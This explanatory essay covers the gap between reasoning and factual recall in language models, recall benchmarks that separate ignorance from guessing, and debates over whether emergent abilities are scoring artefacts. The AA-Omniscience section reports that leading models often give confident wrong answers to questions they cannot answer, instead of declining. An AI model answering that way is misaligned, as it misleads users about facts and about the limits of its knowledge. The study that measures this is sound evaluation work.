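One explanation is that each fact uses some of a model's limited storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country, and measured how much information the models could store. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore store about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model of VibeThinker's size could store about 6 billion bits.

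The limit assumes ideal training, so real models probably store much less. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites another team's estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. It also explains why facts are hard to compress. Even if a model can guess that a university was founded in the last 500 years, it needs about 9 more bits to store the exact year. Each additional university needs about 9 more bits, whereas a method for solving equations needs to be stored only once, however many equations it solves.

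Li tested this with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, leaving out any that a model could answer by calculation. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. That figure probably overstates the fit a little, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions on which larger models do better.

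Li's result on change over time is more important for forecasting. Earlier research that Li cites found that the number of parameters needed to reach a given score on ordinary benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. If recall had followed that trend, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed model size. The estimated rise was 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If that holds, a new three-billion-parameter model will reason better than last year's but recall about as much, so small models will increasingly have VibeThinker's profile. Li is the sole author and works at a company, and the result deserves an independent check.

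Experiments that shrink models fit the same explanation. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared models of different sizes and deleted parameters from trained ones. Cutting a model's size by more than 30% significantly reduced its recall of facts from pretraining, but cutting it by 60–70% largely preserved its ability to use information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a long document or learning a function from a few examples. That ability is only part of reasoning, and the experiments predate reasoning training.

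Developers also have to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on a billion tokens. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine budgets to find the best division for different skills. Compared with the usual compromise, the best division for factual questions used more parameters, and the best division for code used more text.

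That could have reflected the training text, 58% of which was rich in facts and 20% of which was code, so Roberts and colleagues varied both shares widely at the smallest compute budget. The best division of compute between parameters and training text shifted, but when the shares were equal, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters than the best model for code. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning to avoid defining it, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. If it does, training a small model on a very large amount of text, perhaps to make it cheap to run, will tend to produce a gap between reasoning and recall even before reasoning training widens it.

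### Separating ignorance from guessing

A recall score doesn't show what a model does when it lacks a fact, and the danger of a strong reasoner with a poor memory depends heavily on that. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that measures both. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer without search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and those four counts give three scores:

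accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, and the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. For every 100 questions, it therefore gave 39 right answers and about 49 wrong ones, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew much less but was slightly more reliable, with an accuracy of 16%, a hallucination rate of 26% and an index of about −6.

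Accuracy has risen a lot since then. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that created the test. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, 44, and Fable 5.1 scored 43 at the setting that gave it 67% accuracy. Fable 5.1's two scores mean that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 70% of the questions it didn't get right. So even the model with the highest accuracy usually answered when it should have declined.

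MiniCPM5-1B, a model with a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A low rate doesn't show that a model recalls facts well, because a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Such a model would also score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the test came out. Accuracy is therefore the right recall score for measuring the gap, with the hallucination rate reported alongside it. The hallucination rate distinguishes Karpathy's imagined core from a strong reasoner that makes up the facts it lacks, since both would have low accuracy.

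### What can distort the gap

GPQA-Diamond alone is a poor test of recall because its questions require both scientific knowledge and reasoning. Xu and colleagues list it under "Knowledge" in their tables, while Wang and colleagues classify it as mainly a reasoning test. If Wang and colleagues are right, the VibeThinker comparison has two reasoning tests and no recall test.

Two models with similar GPQA-Diamond scores can differ much more on a purer recall test such as AA-Omniscience. In Xu and colleagues' table, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 85.7% on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.1%. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5's accuracy was 39%, while Jackson and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got 16%. GPQA-Diamond may therefore understate how far reasoning exceeds recall in a model that reasons its way to some of the answers, and VibeThinker's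 true gap could well be larger than the one in the table.

Thinking before answering also improves recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, using two sets of short factual questions that mostly have no steps to work through. They measured pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on one set. Even with 100 attempts, models with reasoning switched off missed facts that they could produce with it on.

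Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation alone. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of one set of questions correctly on a single attempt and 45.7% of the other. When Gekhman and colleagues gave it "Let me think." repeated to the length of its original chain of thought, those figures rose to 26.2% and 55.4%. Adding more filler improved accuracy only up to a certain length.

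The rest seems to come from recalling related facts on the way to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit. However, reasoning that contained an invented fact was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that thinking hurts performance in history and political science. But most of their models had no reasoning training and were only prompted to think. QwQ, which had reasoning training, gained 4.1 points in history and improved in 12 of 13 fields. For models with reasoning training, researchers should measure recall with thinking on and off and report both. If they measure it only with thinking on, the model's reasoning raises its recall score and makes the gap between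 reasoning and recall look smaller. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues' reasoning gain must include some improved recall.

Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that a model can pick out a familiar answer without being able to produce or derive it. Wang and colleagues tested six models on science and mathematics questions after replacing the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy typically fell by about 35 percentage points. It fell by about one point when they kept the correct option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong one. So the models relied heavily on seeing the right answer, and asking them to write out their reasoning reduced this reliance only partly. Picking "none of the above" also requires a model to reject every other option, which is harder in itself and may explain some of the drop.

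Using multiple-choice tests for recall but not for reasoning can also distort the gap. A model can raise its recall score by guessing or recognizing the right option, but neither helps with a competition problem that needs a number as its answer. Using open questions for both kinds of test avoids this distortion.

### Whether reasoning can be separated from knowledge

A more basic objection is that the gap can't grow very large, because reasoning depends on stored facts. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke points out that people learn methods from concrete examples and apply them more generally only after much practice. If models learn the same way, removing their knowledge of the examples might remove the methods too. He also suggests that good reasoning may need broad abstractions, such as "animal" and not only "dog", which larger models seem to have and small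 ones may lack room for.

VibeThinker is evidence against a strong version of this. If its scores hold up, three billion parameters are enough for excellent reasoning in mathematics and programming. But those fields need relatively few facts, and VibeThinker had plenty of opportunity to learn them, because Xu and colleagues started from a model specialised in code and trained it on worked solutions by stronger models. They claim only that a small model is enough for reasoning with checkable answers, while broad knowledge needs a large one. Goedecke could still be right about medicine or law, where a good argument often depends on knowing which of thousands of details matters.

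Models with search tools still need some stored knowledge. The launch announcement for the recall test *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a software standard). A model that doesn't know the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and then reason from the wrong documents.

Studies of what happens inside models haven't settled whether recall and reasoning take place in different layers. Yang and colleagues compared the activity in each layer of a network during fast and slow answers. The lower layers behaved similarly and the higher ones differed, so they conclude that recall takes place mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in the lower layers between recall benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks, and their measurements depended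 heavily on how each question ended.

A more direct test would be to give a small model and a large one the same hard medical questions, first without and then with the relevant facts in the prompt. If the small model lacks only facts, it should nearly match the large one once it has them. If it still does much worse, either its reasoning depends on knowledge that a short list of facts can't replace, or it reasons less well in medicine than its mathematics scores suggest. In both cases, a gap measured on competition problems would overstate how well the model reasons elsewhere.

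## Checking whether a jump comes from the metric

A strict scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Results like GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit sums lead people to expect surprises from larger models, and since 2022 researchers have argued over how many sudden gains come from the scoring. The answer matters a lot for models that reason well, because reasoning tests usually give credit only for a correct final answer.

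### How BIG-bench measured breakthroughs

BIG-bench is a large collection of tests for language models. By the count in *Beyond the imitation game*, the paper that introduced it, 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. To pick out the tasks on which models improved abruptly, the project used a measure called breakthroughness. Line up the models in a family from smallest to largest, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be their scores on a task. Then

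breakthroughness = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The numerator is the total rise, and the denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next. The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score. If five models score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60, the result is 60/15 = 4, while scores of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 60 give 60/1 = 60.

A scoring rule that gives every weak model almost zero can by itself produce very high values of this measure. If the four smaller models in the second example had scored 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the result would have been 600, although the final jump would have been practically the same.

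Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that tasks with gradual, predictable improvement commonly involved a lot of knowledge or memorisation. Tasks with breakthroughs often involved several steps or components, or else "brittle metrics". These two explanations for the breakthroughs overlap, because people often score a task with many steps by its final answer alone. The jumps may therefore come from the metric, even though the results appear to support the claim that reasoning arrives in jumps and recall doesn't.

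### A list of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results on several families of models and gave the debate its definition of an emergent ability, the one used here. On a graph of such an ability, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size and then climbs well above it. These are some of their examples:

| Ability | Model family and size at which it appeared | Operations used in training |
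|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working on 8-digit addition | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from a chain of thought on mathematics word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU, the 57-subject exam | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
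| Beating chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could change, since better training data could bring out an ability in a smaller model. A flat curve can also be misleading. On the Word in Context benchmark, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested one that reads text in both directions, but Google's PaLM later succeeded without that change because it was larger.

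Apparent jumps aren't confined to reasoning. MMLU, which relies heavily on knowledge, is also on the list. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on it, on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Wei and colleagues accepted that exact match, which counts an answer only if it is entirely correct, could hide gradual progress. But they called this "at best an incomplete explanation" because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where a model only chooses a label. On six BIG-bench tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved among small models whose scores were still flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

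### How steady progress can look like a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the scoring explanation into a formula. Suppose a task needs L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all of them to be right, so

exact match ≈ p^L

For a task with L = 10 steps, raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.80 to 0.95 to 0.99 raises the exact-match score from 0.11 to 0.60 to 0.90. The average number of wrong steps, L(1 − p), falls from 2 to 0.5 to 0.1. The first increase in p adds 49 points to the exact-match score, although the model was already getting four steps in five right.

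In their version each step is one token, for example one digit of a sum, and p comes from the loss. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the formula becomes

exact match ≈ e^(−L × loss)

The table below applies it to ten-token answers from a hypothetical family of models, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
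|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test with 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero. A developer who had trained only the first and last of the five models would see a jump from zero to 61%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo name two causes of apparent jumps besides the metric: tests too small to measure weak models, and too few large models.

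Multiple-choice grading can have a similar effect on a single question. If there are two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its answer goes from wrong to right. A continuous metric such as the Brier score changes less abruptly. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, so it falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is false. With ten steps and a per-step accuracy p of 0.95, independent errors give an exact-match score of 60%. If the model instead got every step wrong in 5% of problems and made no errors in the rest, the same number of errors would give a score of 95%.

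### Three experiments on the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. They had four models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answers had four or five digits. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. With more test problems, even the small models did better than chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

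This is good evidence, because only the scoring changed. But the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a smooth line through four points can't rule out an abrupt change between those two sizes.

The second experiment surveyed BIG-bench using the breakthroughness formula under the name "emergence score". Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most five of 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list of cases, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Google's LaMDA models also jumped on some tasks under multiple-choice grading, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score.

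The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-bench results use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also counted a case as emergent only if its score exceeded 100. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, criticises this cutoff as notably stringent. In the five-model example above, a 60-point rise would qualify only if the typical step between neighbouring models was less than 0.6 points.

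In the third experiment, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt gains. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly with size when measured by average error, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when measured by the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff. Networks that recognise handwritten characters also appeared to jump when they were scored on getting every character in a group right. So a metric can create a jump, but this doesn't prove that one created any particular jump in the published results.

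Chance could explain some of the remaining cases. The paper reports at least 220 BIG-bench tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million), so a few could easily show a jump by luck.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models appear to be mirages, but they explicitly didn't deny that models can have such abilities. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and people often cite it as proof that emergent abilities don't exist. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) makes that claim without qualification in its headline.

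### What the scoring explanation leaves open

Researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly, according to the book-length *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Wei gives the fullest reply to critics of the idea in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

He argues that people often want a fully correct answer. If the question is 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but neither is useful, and any rule for how much credit 37 deserves would be arbitrary. The same goes for many dangerous abilities. A program meant to break into a server either works or doesn't, and if it works, the harm is the same even if earlier attempts had been getting steadily closer by edit distance.

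Wei's other main argument, which matters more for forecasting, is that finding a continuous metric that rose smoothly after the fact doesn't show that anyone predicted the jump or could have. He had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. He suggested testing this by measuring loss and accuracy in small models, predicting a large model's loss, and converting that prediction into an exact-match score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had offered an explanation of why some changes were sharp, and Wei's test would check whether those changes were also predictable.

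Wei also argued that some curves do not become smooth under a better metric. When models transliterate from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On some other tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. The 2025 survey also rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes.

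In some of his examples, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The formula can't produce this from steady progress, because p^L always rises when p does. Either the models were getting worse at the individual steps, or the formula doesn't describe the task.

Critics also argued that plots of emergent abilities could exaggerate a bend because they usually put model size on a logarithmic scale. Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear scale and still found a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others thought the curve would be smooth if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei agreed that this was reasonable in theory, but replied that scores stay flat below some size, so extrapolating from smaller models would not predict the rise.

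*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group, raises the more general doubt that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of the probability of each token. It also notes that sharp transitions are common in mathematics, such as the appearance of cliques in random graphs. Suppose you link each pair of people in a large crowd at random, with a given probability. As you raise that probability, a clique of a given size, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, goes from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present over a narrow range. This jump doesn't come from the scoring, but a mathematician can calculate in advance where it will happen.

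### Why wrong options affect multiple-choice scores

The 2023 paper had offered the Brier score as a continuous alternative to multiple-choice grading. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that using it doesn't make scores easier to predict. The problem arises before grading, when a testing program divides the probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer by the total probability for all the listed options. The result therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

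Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but the right option's share of the combined probability has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the larger model is graded wrong where the small one was graded right. Something like this is plausible in practice, because a model that learns more about a subject may also learn which wrong answers sound sensible.

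Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a family's scores and the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. When that probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, the share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and grading each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations again.

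Forecasting a multiple-choice score therefore also requires predicting how the probability of the wrong answers will change. This applies to recall tests as much as to reasoning tests. The benchmarks included MMLU, and the measures ranked in much the same order of predictability across most benchmarks and model families. However, these were ordinary pretrained models without reasoning training.

### When a small success rate looks like zero

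If a model's true chance of passing each item is 0.001, it will score zero on a 100-item test about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A model with ten times that chance will still score zero about 37% of the time. If both score zero, a reader could easily conclude that neither model had begun to learn the task.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by giving models more attempts. Its method, PassUntil, runs a model on one item repeatedly until it has passed r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. The researchers usually set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect pass rates of around one in 100,000. Small models that score zero on the usual tests improved steadily with size.

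PassUntil partly addresses Wei's complaint about partial credit because, unlike a change of metric, it measures the score that people care about. It doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time and hides any small improvement. It also takes a lot of compute, since the hardest items need the most attempts.

Hu and colleagues used these pass rates to make the kind of prediction Wei had asked for. If loss follows a scaling law and a right answer requires a string of right tokens, the pass rate should be

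pass rate ≈ e^(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. Taking logarithms twice gives ln(−ln(pass rate)) = ln c − α·ln N, so a graph of the left side against ln N should be a straight line. A longer answer increases c, which shifts the line up without changing its slope.

They trained models with between 30 million and 1.5 billion parameters, fitted curves to their results and predicted the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and measured 5.990%, an error of 0.05%. The abstract highlights that result, but it was the best of four. A second HumanEval prediction, for models trained on different text, was off by 2.9%. They missed by 1.7% on a task about dates and by 19% on one that requires guessing films from emoji. These are still good predictions for tasks on which the model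 passes as little as 0.3% of the time. But the larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one they had fitted, which is a short extrapolation. (Methods that reach further need more than this formula.)

The straight line also helps identify gains that compounding steps can't explain. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the models improved faster than a straight line allows, and the researchers could fit curves only afterwards. They proved that multi-step reasoning would instead make progress slow down relative to the line, because the steps that improve quickly drive the early gains and the slowest step then holds back the whole task. They tentatively suggest that a large model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over, but they admit that they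 tested this only superficially.

### A test in five steps

To check a particular jump, researchers should give all the models the same prompt. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that apparent new abilities may reflect the prompting technique, such as putting worked examples in the prompt.

1. Rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric. For a short answer, use the log probability of the correct text or the number of wrong tokens. For a multiple-choice question, take the probability before the testing program divides it among the listed options. Choose the metric in advance, because a search through 40 metrics will probably turn up one that looks smooth.

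2. Raise the resolution with more items or more attempts at each. Zero passes in 100 independent attempts rules out only pass rates above about 3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass when the true rate is 0.001, you need about 3,000 attempts. For long reasoning, repeated attempts are also the best substitute for the first step, because many different workings can lead to the right answer and the probability of any one of them isn't the pass rate.

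3. Inspect single items. Hu and colleagues compared an easy HumanEval problem, on which pass rates rose with model size, with a hard one on which they stayed near zero, and the average would have concealed the difference. A jump in the average can also come from a batch of nearly identical questions, or from a model that has started writing its answers in the format the marking program accepts.

4. Repeat across seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the text. If five runs with different seeds jump at very different sizes, a single run doesn't reveal much about where the next jump will be. Outsiders can't retrain a released model, and developers won't retrain a very expensive one just for this, so they have to make do with fresh questions, new attempts and other model families. That won't show how much depended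 on the training run, but it does guard against picking one lucky result out of thousands.

5. Ask whether the continuous curve would have predicted the threshold score. Fit the curve using only the smaller models, extend it to the larger one, convert the result into the original score, and compare it with what the larger model achieved.

As an invented example of the last step, suppose three models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters have losses of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.245 per step on a ten-step task, so the loss falls by 30% each time the size triples. Their exact-match scores should be 0.7%, 3% and 9%. After three more triplings, a model with 243 billion parameters should have a loss of 0.084 per step and an exact-match score of about 43%. A straight line through the first and third scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have predicted only about 20%.

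If the large model scores 45%, the scoring explains the jump, and a forecaster with those three small models could have predicted it. A score of 90% would need a loss of about 0.01 per step, an eighth of the forecast, unless the errors had become much more concentrated in a few problems. It helps to check the conversion on the small models first, because errors are rarely independent. If the 9-billion-parameter model scores 15% where the formula gives 9%, the formula already underestimates scores on this task.

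The fifth step matters most to a forecaster, because a smooth curve in the first step shows only that the jump depends on the scoring. If the small models' losses were never measured, or scatter too much to fit a curve, the jump was still unpredicted in practice.

### Why long reasoning is affected more than recall

Recalling the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas takes one short answer, so L is close to 1 and the score is close to p. A mathematics problem may take 50 steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the final answer wrong. If p, the chance of getting a step right, improves from 95% to 99%, the score on 50-step problems rises from 8% to 61%, while the score on one-step questions rises only from 95% to 99%.

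BIG-bench found that knowledge-heavy tasks improve gradually, as this would lead us to expect. Length is one reason, and another is that a recall test covers hundreds of facts, from famous to obscure, and a larger model learns some of them before others. Even if a model learned each fact suddenly, its average score would rise smoothly. Reasoning problems that need the same method are more likely to become solvable together. Scores on a mathematics test that mixed 3-step and 50-step problems would also rise more gradually than scores on a test with only long problems.

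Reasoning training weakens the link between the length of a model's working and its score, because the model can go back and correct mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error in 5% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors. Only 0.5% of steps then contain an uncorrected error, so it scores 78% on 50-step problems instead of 8%. If the next model improves only at checking, the score can rise by 70 percentage points while the error rate on first attempts stays the same. Forecasters therefore need to measure how often a model corrects its errors, which average loss on ordinary text doesn't show.

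Long reasoning also magnifies forecasting errors. If a model gets 98% of steps right and the forecast was 97%, the forecast is off by one point on a one-step question. On problems that need 50 correct steps, the same forecast predicts a score of 22%, but the model scores 36%. So even when the scoring fully explains a jump, the score on a long task can be much harder to predict than the underlying skill. The gap is smaller at the extremes. If the model gets 99.9% of steps right and the forecast was 99.8%, the predicted score on 50-step problems is 90% and the actual score is 95%.

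Researchers who compare strong reasoners with other models therefore need to report forecast errors on a continuous metric as well as in exact match. In exact match alone, reasoning on long problems will probably look less predictable than recall on one-line factual questions, even if the skill at each step is equally predictable in both. If the difference disappears on the continuous metric, the reasoning itself is no harder to forecast, but anyone who needs to know whether a model can finish a 50-step task still has to allow for the larger error in exact match.

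## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, because abrupt changes also appear in loss and in networks' internal activity. Most of these cases come from tracking a single network during training, so they don't directly show a forecaster how next year's model will differ from this year's. But they are the best evidence on what causes a real jump and whether anyone could have predicted it.

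### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. Here, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network had about 400,000 parameters and received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it started with no information that 49 comes after 48.

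Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps, each an adjustment of the parameters, it got nearly all the training examples right. It had very little success on the unseen half until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. They named this late success grokking. A continuous metric doesn't smooth it out, because the loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Anyone extrapolating the loss during that rise would have predicted that the network would keep getting worse.

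The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a different table, when the training set held 25–30% of the entries, each 1% cut in the training data lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, performance on the training examples and on unseen ones improved at closer to the same time.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait before grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, then studied the finished network until they understood how it added. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds by rotating, so sums wrap round at 113. It does this on five circles, each with a different angle per unit, and the right answer is the one that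 fits all five.

They went back through training with two new measures. The first is the network's loss when they keep only the part of its output that comes from the five circles. The second is its loss on the training examples when they remove only that part, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. The table gives the results in epochs, or complete passes through the training examples.

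| Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | It memorises the training examples and makes no use of the circles |
| 1,400–9,400 | Still high | The circle method forms gradually and takes over from memory on the training examples |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | The remaining memorised answers disappear |

So the network had built the method well before its test results improved. A warning sign appeared thousands of epochs ahead, but Nanda and colleagues could define it only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network. They also say they have no way to predict when the drop will come. A cruder sign, the sum of the squared parameters, fell steadily during the long middle phase. Measuring it requires no knowledge of the method, but it doesn't indicate which ability will emerge.

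Grokking also occurs outside reasoning tasks and neural networks. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression. It seems to occur when a system can memorise a small set of examples and then keeps training on them. Pretraining uses vastly more text and repeats it much less, and according to Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the numerical findings carry over to it. Reasoning training, in which a model attempts the same problems many times, looks a little more like the grokking setup, but none of these experiments used reasoning training.

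### Induction heads

A second abrupt change happens in ordinary pretraining and involves induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next.

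Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model benefits from context, they subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Since loss is −ln p, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, so it can't be an artifact of a threshold metric.

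Some predictions got worse after the change. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models were worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. One-layer transformers can't normally form these heads, and they never gained much from context. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models did gain from context, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, from about 15 snapshots of each training run.

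The context score itself gave little warning of the change. But the window fell at roughly the same number of training tokens in models of different sizes, so a developer who had seen it in a small model could have expected it in a large one. In theoretical work on a simplified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes the time about four times as long. This result is closer to a forecast than anything in the work on grokking, though it applies to a deliberately minimal task.

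### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

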